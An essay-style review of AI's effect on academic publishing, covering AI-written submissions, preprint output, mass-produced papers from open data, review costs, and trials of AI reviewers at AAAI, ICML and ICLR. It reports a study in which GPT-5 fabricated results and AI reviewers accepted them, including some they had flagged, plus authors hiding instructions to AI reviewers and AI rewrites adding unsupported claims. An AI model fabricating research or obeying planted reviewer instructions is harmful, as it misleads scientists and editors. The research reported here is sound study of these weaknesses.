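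The editor decides after receiving the reviewers' reports. Editors rarely accept good papers at once. They usually invite the authors to revise and resubmit, and the paper often goes back to the same reviewers. Large conferences follow similar steps but must handle thousands of papers by a fixed date, and they send most of them to reviewers.

### The signals that used to be expensive to fake

Some deputy editors at Organization Science handle more than 250 manuscripts a year, so they can't read each one closely. An editor with that load looks for quick signs of quality. Fluent, precise prose suggests that the author understands the subject, and a sensible list of references suggests that she has read the literature. A long paper with data and several analyses must have taken months, and few people would spend months on something they thought was worthless. None of these signs shows that a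 result is right, but they used to be hard to produce without doing some of the work.

A language model can now produce polished text in minutes. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, said in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles "a kind of sheen" while the underlying argument "isn't quite there". In *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, the organisers of that track, which is for argumentative papers, made a similar complaint about "slick" text. They required authors to write most of the text themselves.

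References have become unreliable in a different way. Dahl describes a researcher who lets a chatbot draft part of a paper and submits it with a citation to a work that doesn't exist. She didn't mean to deceive anyone, and the forms in which authors vouch for their papers have no category for this kind of mistake. One of his readers replied that an accidental false reference is impossible, because authors should list only works they have consulted. That is the right standard, but an editor who sees a false reference still can't tell whether the author was dishonest or careless.

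Dahl also thinks that effort once worked as a moral check. Someone who wanted a fake paper had to find and pay a paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts and places on the author list, so she knew she was cheating. A researcher who asks a chatbot to draft her paper can tell herself that the ideas are hers and the chatbot only helped with the writing.

Editors could look for new signals, but these may not last either. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) draws a lesson from the replication crisis, in which many published results, especially in psychology, did not hold up when researchers repeated the studies. Reformers recommended habits such as preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data. When journals require such habits, authors put their effort into displaying them and neglect things that earn no credit, such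 as better theory. A language model would presumably be good at displaying them too.

### Five years of submissions to Organization Science

Outsiders usually see only the papers a journal publishes. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, could also study the rejected ones because all four are editors of Organization Science. They examined 6,957 first submissions between January 2021 and February 2026, and 10,389 reviews typed directly into the journal's system. Pangram, a commercial detector, estimated the share of each abstract and review that was written by AI, from 0 to 100%.

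Submissions to the journal were 42% higher in January 2024–November 2025 than in January 2022–November 2023. ChatGPT was already available for a full year of the earlier period, so the comparison understates the change if authors were using it to submit more papers in 2023. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the journal's submissions rose by 20%.

The number of papers with little or no AI writing fell, while every category with more AI writing grew. By February 2026, most submissions showed some AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI is the main reason for the increase in submissions. That may be true, but these counts can't establish it. The counts would look much the same if the journal's regular authors had all started using chatbots and the extra papers had come from a growing field.

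The abstracts also became harder to read. Their average score on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on words per sentence and syllables per word, was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than in January 2021. Abstracts with higher AI scores tended to be less readable (a correlation of −0.4). They contained more jargon and more nouns like "operationalization". Their strengths were less passive voice, less hedging and more specific details such as numbers. The editors treat the overall change as a decline in the quality of writing, but the formula measures only difficulty, and long words lower the score whether or not they are necessary.

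Papers with a lot of AI writing did badly with editors, as these outcomes for submissions after the release of ChatGPT show.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

A little AI writing seems harmless, since the difference in invitations to revise between the first two rows could easily be chance. Papers with more than 30% AI writing fared worse. When the rows are combined, editors desk-rejected 62% of these papers and 43% of the rest. The gap is 19 percentage points, although the editorial's text gives it as nearly 30. The editors probably didn't know which papers were AI-written and just thought these papers were worse.

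When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author with high and low AI scores, the link between AI use and rejection disappeared. So AI use may not itself make a paper worse, and a high score may mainly identify authors whose papers the editors would have rejected anyway. Perhaps people with weak papers turn to AI as a last resort. The team acknowledges this, and points out that the journal's workload is the same either way.

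They also looked into why researchers use AI. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began to rank business schools by their publications in 24 journals, including Organization Science. Some schools responded by publishing much more in those journals. The team matched 48 of them with 48 schools that had published equally often before 2005 but responded less. After ChatGPT's release, submissions from the responsive schools rose more, by about five a month in total. None of that extra growth was in papers with little or no AI writing, which supports the idea that pressure to publish drives the use of AI. But more than half of it was in papers with 15–30% AI writing, which do perfectly well. The ranking seems to have encouraged more assisted papers than machine-written ones.

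An independent test that the team cites found that an earlier version of Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human texts and missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of AI-written ones, depending on the model. That is accurate enough to measure trends across thousands of papers, but the team advises against rejecting papers automatically because of their scores. Pangram detects only AI writing, so a paper whose author used AI for every analysis but wrote the text by hand would get a low score. The team also scored 230 full manuscripts and found a good deal of AI writing in the bodies of papers whose abstracts had scored low, so some of the "human" papers in the table are partly machine-written. Pangram's maker gave the team free credits and technical help.

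Editors who now find AI-written papers easy to reject may find it harder in two years, as newer models come into use. Cohen notes in *AI is flooding peer review* that much of the AI writing in the study probably came from older models, whose prose was clumsier and easier to spot.

So far the journal has kept its standards by expanding from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60. Almost all the papers it publishes still have abstracts with AI scores below 15%. More than 30% of the reviews now contain some AI writing. Of the 412 papers with the highest AI scores that the journal rejected, about eight had appeared in other journals when the team checked, none of them selective. Eight papers are too few to support much of a conclusion, but they show that a rejected machine-written paper can be published elsewhere after a second set of reviewers has spent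 time on it.

### More preprints, and harder prose

Submission numbers from one journal can't show whether researchers are writing more papers or just sending more of them to that journal. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, examined 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mainly for social science and law).

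The researchers identified users of language models by their vocabulary. They measured how often each word appeared in abstracts written before 2023, when almost nobody had a chatbot to help with writing, then had GPT-3.5 rewrite those abstracts and measured again. They classed a later abstract as AI-assisted if its vocabulary was closer to the rewritten abstracts than to the originals. They counted an author as a user from the first such paper onwards, and compared changes in each user's output with changes in the output of similar authors who had no flagged papers. They excluded the core fields of AI research from this comparison because those fields were growing fast for other reasons.

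After their first flagged paper, users posted 36.2% more on arXiv than the comparison would predict, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. (Gartenberg and colleagues cite 36% for all three, but that figure is only for arXiv.)

These effects are large, but I would trust their direction more than their size, because the study's design leaves some doubt about how much of them AI caused. Suppose a biologist finishes three projects in the same spring and asks ChatGPT to help write them up because she is short of time. In the data, she starts using AI and her output jumps, but the projects were already finished. Comparing her with similar biologists doesn't solve this, since they may not have had three projects ready. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that when researchers adopt AI may depend on their productivity, and that people who choose to use it may differ from those who don't.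 The method also can't identify which co-author used the chatbot, and it misses anyone who edits the text heavily.

The team then tested whether polished writing was still a sign of good research. They measured writing complexity with the same Flesch formula, reversed so that harder text scored higher. As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to have been published. Among AI-assisted papers the link was reversed, and those with the most complex writing were the least likely to have been published.

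Publication is a slow and uneven measure, so the researchers repeated the test on all 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024 and found the same pattern. That conference makes rejected papers and reviewers' scores public, which removes the problem of papers still waiting for a decision.

Among AI-assisted papers, those with the most complex prose received lower scores from reviewers. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak work, but the lower scores suggest that it didn't disguise it very well. It does seem to have taken up reviewers' time, because they can no longer judge a paper's quality from its prose and have to read it properly. Another possible explanation for the lower scores is that the most complex text came from authors who left the most to the chatbot, and those authors may have had the weakest studies to begin with.

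Both studies found that AI makes academic prose harder to read, but they differ on whether readable prose used to help a paper. At Organization Science, papers with more readable abstracts had a slightly better chance of getting past the editors, whereas on the preprint servers, human authors who wrote harder text did better. Management scholars and physicists may well have different tastes, so an editor in one field can't simply rely on another field's rule of thumb.

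### Papers mined from public health data

Some papers need so little original work that authors can produce hundreds of them from one template. NHANES, a long-running American health survey, combines interviews with physical examinations and blood tests, and anyone can download the results. An author picks one measurement and one disease, tests whether they are associated, and writes up the answer. Similarly, the Global Burden of Disease study publishes estimates for hundreds of diseases in about 200 countries, so an author can change the disease or the country and keep the rest of the paper.

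Anyone who tests enough possible links will find some that look real by chance. With 100 measurements and 50 diseases, there are 5,000 possible pairs. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about 250 of them would appear to be linked even if no real link existed. Each could become a paper with correct numbers and a plausible explanation, such as inflammation. A reviewer of one such paper has no way of knowing about the other 4,999 tests, much as a reader of an AI Scientist paper doesn't see the discarded runs.

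Tulsi Suchak, Matt Spick and colleagues searched the literature for NHANES papers that linked a single factor to a single health condition, and reported in *PLOS Biology* in 2025 that they had found 341 over about a decade. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, compared with 190 in 2024 by early October. Many used only some of the survey's years without a clear reason, which can be a sign that the authors had looked for a subset that gave a result. Because the search selected papers by their design, it can't show which authors used AI or bought their paper from a mill.

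AI can now apply the formula without a person. In *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop*, Barnett and Spick (2026) say they produced a plausible new paper in 30 minutes without a human choosing the hypothesis or interpreting the results. They estimate that for some datasets, which they don't name, mass-produced papers outnumber legitimate ones by ten to one. They give this estimate in a short essay without showing the calculation, so it deserves some caution.

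Open data was partly meant to prevent fraud by letting others check the work. Some publishers now automatically reject papers that use large open datasets. This protects reviewers, but it also hurts epidemiologists who have good questions and can't afford their own surveys. Barnett and Spick call such bans a second-best solution and would prefer researchers to register a plan before they get the data. They concede that fraudsters could respond by registering thousands of plans.

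### What it costs to review 21,575 papers

NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290 of them, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*. Suppose each submission gets four reviews and each review takes four hours. Then

21,575 × 4 × 4 = 345,200 hours,

or about 170 people working full time for a year. AI CERTs, a training company, puts the number of reviewers at 20,518, which works out at about 17 hours each. This leaves out the senior reviewers who write the meta-reviews, and everyone's time in discussions with authors.

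Generating the same number of papers would cost about $3 million at $140 each, the price Jeff Clune gave for the AI Scientist. The reviewers' time would be worth about $17 million at $50 an hour, and would equal the cost of generating the papers only at $8.75 an hour.

A more realistic case is that AI-written papers add 10% to NeurIPS submissions rather than replace them all. Whoever submitted them would pay about $300,000 in total, and the conference would need another 34,500 hours of unpaid work. Careful authors would also spend time choosing which papers to submit, but careless ones could leave that to the reviewers.

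Writing a paper used to take much more work than reviewing it. If a student needs a semester for a first workshop paper, as Jodi Schneider estimated, that is around 600 hours of work, compared with 16 hours of reviewing. Authors therefore had good reason to drop a weak paper before submitting it, but they have much less reason at $140 a paper. Someone whose papers had only a 5% chance of acceptance would pay an average of $2,800 for each accepted paper, which is less than some universities pay in bonuses for a single publication.

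### Problems that are older than chatbots

Peer review had problems before ChatGPT existed. The two NeurIPS committees that disagreed so often did so in 2021. Gartenberg and colleagues also point out that *Nature* began to require outside review for all articles only in 1973, and *The Lancet* in 1976. Lamar Pierce, one of the four researchers and the editor-in-chief of *Organization Science*, says in WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026) that journals should start from scratch and ask how best to evaluate and promote great research, rather than how to adjust peer review to AI.

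Reviewers were also becoming scarcer. One of Dahl's readers, citing the previous year's report, wrote that researchers' availability to review had fallen by almost a third between 2018 and 2024. Chatbots were not yet common for most of that period. Across ScholarOne journals, editors issued 1.69 desk rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025.

Submissions are growing for several reasons, some of them good. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports that CVPR, a large computer vision conference, received 16,092 papers for its 2026 meeting, 24% more than the year before. Its submissions have more than doubled in five years. AI research has gained much more money and many more students over that time, so the conference would have grown even if no author had used AI to write.

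Dahl's figures are also ambiguous. Submissions rose 81% in a year at journals that had received fewer than 15 in a quarter of 2025, and 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. This would fit people sending low-effort papers to the journals least able to screen them, but Dahl adds that it would also fit honest growth in countries and fields that are new to publishing. Part of the difference may be a statistical effect, since a group of journals chosen for having a quiet quarter will usually be busier when measured again. Whatever the cause, small journals with part-time editors have the fewest people to handle the extra submissions.

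AI also removes an injustice in scientific publishing, where a chemist in Seoul has to spend time on English grammar that a colleague in Boston can spend on chemistry. Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest gains in output among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, ranging from 43% on arXiv to 89.3% on bioRxiv. Authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained between 23.7% and 46.2%. Names and addresses are a crude guide to who speaks English at home, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI had made it easier to write in a second language.

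Organization Science received more papers, but the odds of acceptance did not improve. Teams based entirely outside the main English-speaking countries had a desk-rejection rate about 32 percentage points higher than other teams, after the editors adjusted for readability and AI use. Using AI did not narrow the gap. Language may explain only a small part of it, and differences in topic, methods and training, or bias among the editors, may also contribute.

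Editors' response to the growing number of submissions could also hurt these authors. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge a paper by its prose may rely on the author's reputation and university instead. A famous name is still hard to fake, but it would be a poor guide to the work of a good chemist at a university the editor has never heard of.

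## When AI systems review and rank research

Many reviewers at overloaded conferences already use language models, and some conferences have begun to run their own AI reviewers. An AI can assist a human reviewer, for example by explaining a difficult passage or criticising a draft review, while the person still judges the paper. A conference can also add a separate AI review to the human ones, or let an AI decide which papers a person reads. A reviewer can correct a bad suggestion and a committee can ignore a bad AI review, but people are unlikely to notice if an AI rejects a good paper that no one has read.

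Conferences disagree about whether to allow AI reviewing. In computer architecture, ISCA banned it in 2026, while ASPLOS permitted it with disclosure, according to *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026).

### How an AI reviewer turns a paper into a score

The simplest AI reviewer is a language model that receives a paper and a review form. It writes comments and scores the paper on each criterion and overall. Developers often average the scores from several models, then choose a threshold above which a paper counts as accepted.

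In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) averaged overall scores out of ten from three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1). To choose a threshold, they ran the models on 200 ICLR 2025 submissions with public human decisions. A threshold of 7 gave the acceptance rate closest to the conference's 32%. They also used a looser threshold of 6.67, at which they estimated a paper had at least an even chance of human acceptance. Each model gives a whole number, so a paper with scores of 7, 7 and 6 passes only the looser threshold.

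Without this calibration, an AI reviewer would accept far too many papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for ICLR papers and found averages of 7.3 from GPT models, 6.1 from Claude and 4.3 from people.

More elaborate systems divide the work into steps. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes one that Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) built for the AI conference AAAI-26. It examines a paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, and each stage receives the findings of the earlier ones. The system can run Python code to test a calculation, and it can search the web for related work. It then drafts a review, criticises the draft and revises it. The organisers deliberately had it give no score or recommendation.

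### How much reviewing is already AI-written

Pangram, the company whose detector the editors of Organization Science used, examined all 75,800 reviews of papers at ICLR 2026. It classed 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. The conference allowed reviewers to write with language models, so these reviews did not necessarily break its rules. The label also describes only the wording, so it could apply to a review by someone who read the paper closely and had a chatbot write up her notes.

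If Pangram's error rates match those the independent test found for an earlier version, about 60 of the flagged reviews were written by humans, and the true share of fully AI-written reviews is between 21% and 22%. Those rates may not hold for ICLR's reviews, because many reviewers mix their own sentences with a chatbot's and it is hard to distinguish "fully" from "partly" AI-written text.

Bans on using language models to review papers don't work very well. ICML, another leading machine learning conference, put hidden watermarks in papers in 2026 to catch reviewers who fed them to a language model after agreeing not to. Baumann and colleagues report that the conference flagged about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 submissions as a result. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. Among respondents who were allowed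 limited help, 36.5% admitted at least one prohibited use. Only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers answered, and they may not be typical, but it seems clear that the watermarks missed most of the prohibited use.

### What happened when conferences ran trials

The survey was part of a randomised experiment by Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. A subset of ICML's papers and reviewers was randomly assigned to either the ban or the permissive policy. The policy had almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence, but reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer. These results can help a conference choose between the two policies. They don't show much about how using a language model affects a reviewer's judgement, because many reviewers under the ban used one and some under the permissive policy presumably didn't.

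In 2025, ICLR ran a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews in which an AI gave reviewers comments on their work. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews. At NeurIPS 2024, an assistant that helped authors with the conference's checklist was useful but easy to game.

In autumn 2025, AAAI-26 gave each of the 22,977 papers in its main review process one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones, without replacing anyone with AI. Senior committee members could consult the AI reviews when deciding which papers went on to a second round, and authors whose papers advanced could reply to them.

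Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses, each about one review. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points they hadn't considered. They rated AI reviews worse on three of the nine criteria: overemphasis on minor issues, technical errors in the review, and unhelpful suggestions. Among committee members, 47% thought the AI had found problems that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% thought it had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

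People chose whether to respond, and they knew which reviews came from the AI. Authors were more enthusiastic than committee members, perhaps in part because the AI review didn't include a score that could count against their paper. NeurIPS designed its 2026 trial to avoid some of these problems. It randomly assigned reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended help or with structured help, and senior reviewers assessed the results without knowing which group they came from. EMNLP, a language-processing conference, chose to show AI reviews only to authors, after the reviews could no longer affect any decision, and to ask them how accurate the reviews were.

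### Speed, errors caught and agreement with people

AAAI's system reviewed all the conference's papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. OpenAI donated the computing credits, but even at full price the cost would be trivial compared with the hundreds of thousands of hours that volunteers give to a large conference.

The staged system also catches a fair number of mistakes. Biswas and colleagues had a language model plant 783 flaws in papers from the previous year's conference. The staged system identified 64% of them, compared with 43% when a model was given a single instruction to review the paper. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on significance (45%). The stage dedicated to significance caught 53% of those flaws, but the system lost some of them when it compiled the final review. Another language model judged whether each review had identified the flaw, and the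 detection rates don't include false alarms, which authors and editors would also have to deal with.

How closely an AI should agree with human decisions depends on how closely people agree with each other. Suppose two committees each accept a quarter of the papers and, as in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, each accepts only about half of the papers the other accepts. The second committee then accepts about 17% of the papers the first rejects. Suppose someone randomly picks one paper the first committee accepted and one it rejected, then uses the second committee's verdicts to guess which is which, tossing a coin when the verdicts match. They would be right about 67% of the time.

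Baumann and colleagues calculated the same measure for 8,015 papers at ICLR 2026 that had at least one human and one AI-written review. Human scores identified the accepted paper 82% of the time, and scores from AI-written reviews 71%. They conclude that human scores are more informative. But the committee based its decisions largely on those human scores, so a high figure is expected. The committee also saw the AI-written reviews, so the 71% is inflated too. An AI reviewer may predict a committee's decision about as well as a second committee would, which is a low standard.

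The team also had AI reviewers assess 60 ICLR papers separately. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with human scores but 0.49 with each other, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The sample is small, but the AI reviewers seem to judge papers by common standards that people don't share.

### Fabricated papers that AI reviewers accepted

Jiang and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers would accept fabricated research. They had GPT-5 invent results, graph them and write complete papers, using five ways of making a paper look convincing. Three OpenAI models then reviewed the papers, which contained no hidden instructions to sway them.

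| How the fabricated paper tried to persuade | Accepted, threshold 7 | Accepted, threshold 6.67 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huge gains over the best earlier method | 67% | 82% | 40% |
| Only favourable comparisons | 32% | 49% | 35% |
| Elaborate statistics | 54% | 70% | 32% |
| Very polished presentation | 44% | 59% | 31% |
| A proof with a hidden gap | 35% | 54% | 34% |
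| All five together | 52% | 69% | 52% |

The widely quoted 82% is the highest result at the looser threshold. The stricter column is more informative because its threshold was meant to accept about 32% of real submissions. Fabricated papers were accepted at least as often as real ones with every method, and twice as often when they reported huge gains.

Some AI reviewers flagged integrity concerns about a paper and recommended it anyway. For example, o3 gave acceptance-level scores to a third of the papers with huge gains that it flagged. On a set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, asking the models to look for fabrication while reviewing raised the share with at least one warning from 57% to 86%, but it also raised the share accepted from 28% to 44%. When its only task was to detect fabrication, o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones. Jiang and colleagues recommend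 a rule that a flagged paper can't be accepted unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. That would at least connect the warning to the decision, but with so many false alarms, senior reviewers would have to check many real papers.

The experiment was a hard test, since an invented table can be perfectly consistent and the reviewers had no code or logs to check it against. Human reviewers might have accepted many of the fabricated papers too, but the experiment didn't include any. The three reviewing models date from spring 2025, so 82% shouldn't be read as the failure rate of AI reviewers in late 2026.

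### Higher scores for the same research

Somewhat newer models showed a related weakness: on average, they scored papers higher after an AI had rewritten them. Baumann and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 the source text of 60 ICLR papers, with an AI review of each, and told them to rewrite the papers. No one ran new experiments or checked the rewritten text. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then reviewed both versions. Across the 24 combinations of four rewriting instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewers, the average score rose by 0.45 points out of ten. All three reviewers raised more scores than they lowered.

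Rewriting a paper cost about 25 cents. The new versions contained more cautious words such as "suggests" and more emphatic ones such as "robust". Some added interpretations that the results didn't support. Authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. Conferences forbid this, but the usual rules don't prevent authors from having an AI improve the prose.

Invented interpretations should have lowered the scores, even if clearer writing deserves some credit. It would help to know whether human reviewers also preferred the rewritten versions. Liu and colleagues cite another study, from August 2026, in which changing the rhetoric but not the reported content altered AI scores. Newer models still had this problem when these tests were run, and the results don't clearly show that they were less affected.

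AI reviewers also focus on different things than human reviewers do. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which standard language models paid more attention to technical validity and less to novelty than human experts did. In a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, people tended to select proposals that human raters had judged more novel, and GPT-4o did not. GPT-4o is an old model, but the most common complaint about AAAI's much better system was also that it misjudged novelty and importance. One possible cause is that models learn from a published literature in which over 85% of results are positive, so they have few examples of failed ideas to learn from. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes this explanation and an experiment to test it.

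### How authors and reviewers could lock each other in

In November 2026 Liu and colleagues published a mathematical model of how authors adapt to what reviewers reward and how reviewers adapt to what authors send them.

Authors in the model do either acceptance-oriented research, designed to please reviewers, or exploratory research, whose worth reviewers may not recognise. Reviewers either check papers carefully or take shortcuts, relying on signs of quality such as a familiar structure or an AI's score. Either kind of author or reviewer can use AI. An author's payoff is the chance of acceptance times the benefit of acceptance, minus the cost of the research. With a benefit of 1, the team's illustrative numbers give these payoffs.

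| | All reviewers are careful | All reviewers take shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented research | 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.10 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory research | 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25 |

If a share y of reviews rely on shortcuts, research aimed at acceptance has an advantage of −0.10 + 0.40y. The advantage is positive when y is above one quarter, so authors start switching to this kind of research while most reviews are still careful.

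A reviewer who takes a shortcut saves time but loses the benefit of an accurate judgement. The saving is larger when more authors are acceptance-oriented, because they add to the workload. If x is the share of such authors, the advantage of taking shortcuts is −0.20 + 0.40x, which is positive when x is above one half.

Authors and reviewers gradually copy whichever approach benefits them more. If the share of authors writing for acceptance and the share of reviewers taking shortcuts both start below their thresholds, the community ends up with exploratory research and careful reviews. If both start above, it ends up with acceptance-oriented papers and shortcut reviews, and no individual gains by changing course. If only one starts above its threshold, the outcome depends on the exact starting point and on which group adapts faster. Both outcomes are stable when authors benefit from exploring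 only if reviews are careful, and reviewers benefit from being careful only if authors explore.

Discovery suffers if the accepted papers have less scientific value in total. In the example, 65% of papers are accepted under either outcome. If an acceptance-oriented paper has 0.6 times the scientific value of an exploratory one, total value falls from 0.65 to 0.39, and counting publications would not reveal the loss. The team assumed the 0.6 figure. If acceptance-oriented papers were worth 1.2 times as much as exploratory ones, the same behaviour would benefit science.

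The problem gets worse when papers take less effort to produce. If authors who aim for acceptance can produce two papers in the time an explorer needs for one, their payoff under careful review is 2 × 0.35 = 0.70, compared with 0.45 for exploration. The good outcome is then no longer stable, even if every reviewer starts out careful.

A conference could pay for careful assessments and use them to decide on a fraction *a* of the papers. If all volunteer reviewers take shortcuts, the advantage of acceptance-oriented work is then −0.10 + 0.40(1 − *a*), which is negative only if *a* is above 0.75. Rewarding careful reviewers also works if the reward exceeds 0.20 in the model's units. The reward can be temporary if it lasts until the new habits sustain themselves. When 80% of authors were acceptance-oriented and 80% of reviewers took shortcuts at the start, a reward of 0.3 had to last about 43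 units of time, which don't correspond to months or years, to keep the old habits from returning.

The model explains why a conference might find it hard to reform one side at a time. It doesn't show that any conference is in this trap, because nobody has measured the payoffs. The most important quantity is how much shortcuts hurt the chances of exploratory work. We can't estimate that from the ICML experiment, which compared different rules about AI rather than careful and careless reviews.

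### The case for accepting the flood

*Let Papers Flow* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that conferences should welcome the extra papers and let software do the first round of review. Most of the team works at a laboratory that Alibaba runs with a university in Singapore, and the April preprint has not been peer reviewed.

The argument by He and colleagues starts from the scarcity of human attention. Committee roles at NeurIPS doubled from about 11,200 in 2022 to 22,400 in 2025, and a conference can't keep doubling its committee without recruiting less experienced people. Limiting submissions would sacrifice replications, negative results and narrow but useful findings, which authors already neglect in favour of papers more likely to be accepted. Giving every paper the same amount of human labour would be unfair, because a laboratory that submits fifty variations on one idea would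 take up fifty times as much of people's time as a laboratory that submits one paper. He and colleagues would give every paper the same automated checks and reserve human attention for the papers that need it.

The software would produce a report instead of a score. In one example, a paper proposes a new way to train chatbots on human preferences. The software confirms that the paper is anonymous, extracts its two main claims and runs its code. It then sends the paper to an expert because the paper omits a closely related method and one result may depend on how the test questions are worded. People would rule on contested papers and appeals, and choose the talks and awards. Routine work that raised no concerns could enter a certified public record quickly, without waiting for an annual deadline.

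This plan avoids some of the problems above. It produces no overall score for an author to inflate, and running the code can expose things that can't be seen in the text. Conferences could adopt it in stages, starting with checks that authors run before they submit.

According to He and colleagues, screening papers with software would save money only if computing, expert time and mistakes together cost less than reviewing every paper by hand. If ordinary review takes 16 hours a paper at $50 an hour, it costs $800. If the software costs $1 a paper and sends 30% of papers to experts who spend 32 hours on each, the average cost is $481. That leaves $319 a paper to cover mistakes. If one submission in ten were flawed and went undetected, the plan would save money only if each such paper did less than $3,190 of damage, or about 64 hours of a researcher's time. A laboratory that builds on a false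 result can easily lose more than that.

They argue that as human time becomes more valuable, the harm from mistakes matters less and the plan looks better. That follows only if mistakes don't waste human time, and they mostly do. However, the formula is biased against the software in one respect, because it omits the harm from flawed papers that human reviewers let through.

A rival proposal, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), relies more on people. Submitters would name one author per paper to help with reviewing, so the number of helpers would grow with the number of papers. The helpers would rank short summaries, and only the finalists would get full reviews. An optional AI check could first turn back papers that aren't ready.

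### When similar models write and judge

Both plans become riskier if the models that judge papers resemble those that write them. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a certain flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 2.7% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, all three miss it 30% of the time, and adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't help. In BadScientist, Jiang and colleagues proved that averaging several reviewers' scores makes the result more reliable, assuming the reviewers judge independently. The average reliably measured how the three models rated a paper, but fabricated papers still passed.

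Human reviewers have biases too, but these tend to differ from person to person, and an author who learns to please one reviewer will probably get others next time. In *What's next for machine learning peer review?*, Wilder feared that researchers would end up writing for the taste of a few language models. But Wilder also handles papers for NeurIPS and finds most of the human reviews there unhelpful for deciding whether to accept a paper.

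Many AI research systems revise a paper in response to an AI reviewer before anyone submits it, which leaves the flaws that the reviewer can't detect. If the conference then uses a similar model, that model will find few flaws and may clear the paper as routine. Similarly, in Dong's audits of scientific programs, the model that had written the programs flagged far fewer of the faulty ones than an outside model did. In the rewriting experiment, GPT reviewers also tended to raise their scores more than Claude reviewers did for papers that GPT models had rewritten. They may favour familiar prose, but no Claude model did any rewriting, so GPT reviewers may just raise their scores more for any rewritten paper.

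He and colleagues acknowledge this risk and want conferences to use several different models, change the checks regularly and protect unconventional work. Using different models helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ, and the correlation of 0.49 between AI reviewers suggests that their mistakes may overlap. The correlation could also mean that AI reviewers recognise real quality that people miss, but their response to rewording makes that less likely.

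A conference can estimate how often its software is wrong by having people review a random sample of the papers the software marks as routine. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar for a committee of AI agents. If the software cleared 10,000 papers and experts needed 16 hours to review each one, checking a sample of 300 would take 4,800 hours, compared with 160,000 for all of them. If 30 of the 300 were flawed, the true rate among all 10,000 would probably be between 7% and 14%. The experts would need the code and logs as well as the papers, and they would have to work without seeing the software's report. A conference that lets an AI reject papers should also sample the rejections, because readers may eventually discover errors in published papers but never see the rejected ones.

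## How research reaches scientists and the public: social media, search and chatbots

After a paper passes review, whether by humans or AI, readers still have to find it. For more than a decade, many scientists found new papers on social media, mainly on Twitter (now X). AI search tools have partly replaced social media for selecting papers, and chatbots explain results to people who don't read the papers themselves.

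### How social media filtered papers

When a scientist recommended a new paper to colleagues who followed her on social media, a specialist who spotted a mistake could reply under the post, where people who had seen the recommendation would also see the objection. Nobody appointed or paid these readers to filter papers. The process worked only if the person recommending a paper had read it and someone who knew better was on the same site and willing to disagree in public.

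Public criticism sometimes worked after private criticism had failed. In April 2022 the European Heart Journal published a trial of whether tweeting about cardiology papers gets them more citations. The European Society of Cardiology's journals had tweeted about a random half of 694 papers, and that half received 12% more citations. An earlier report from the same trial had put the gain at 43%. In *fill in the blank leads to more citations* (2022), a post on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, Phil Davis pointed out that the paper didn't provide access to its data or explain its sample size, although the journal required both. By his calculation, the trial had only a 15% chance of detecting a difference of one citation per paper, and small trials that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it.

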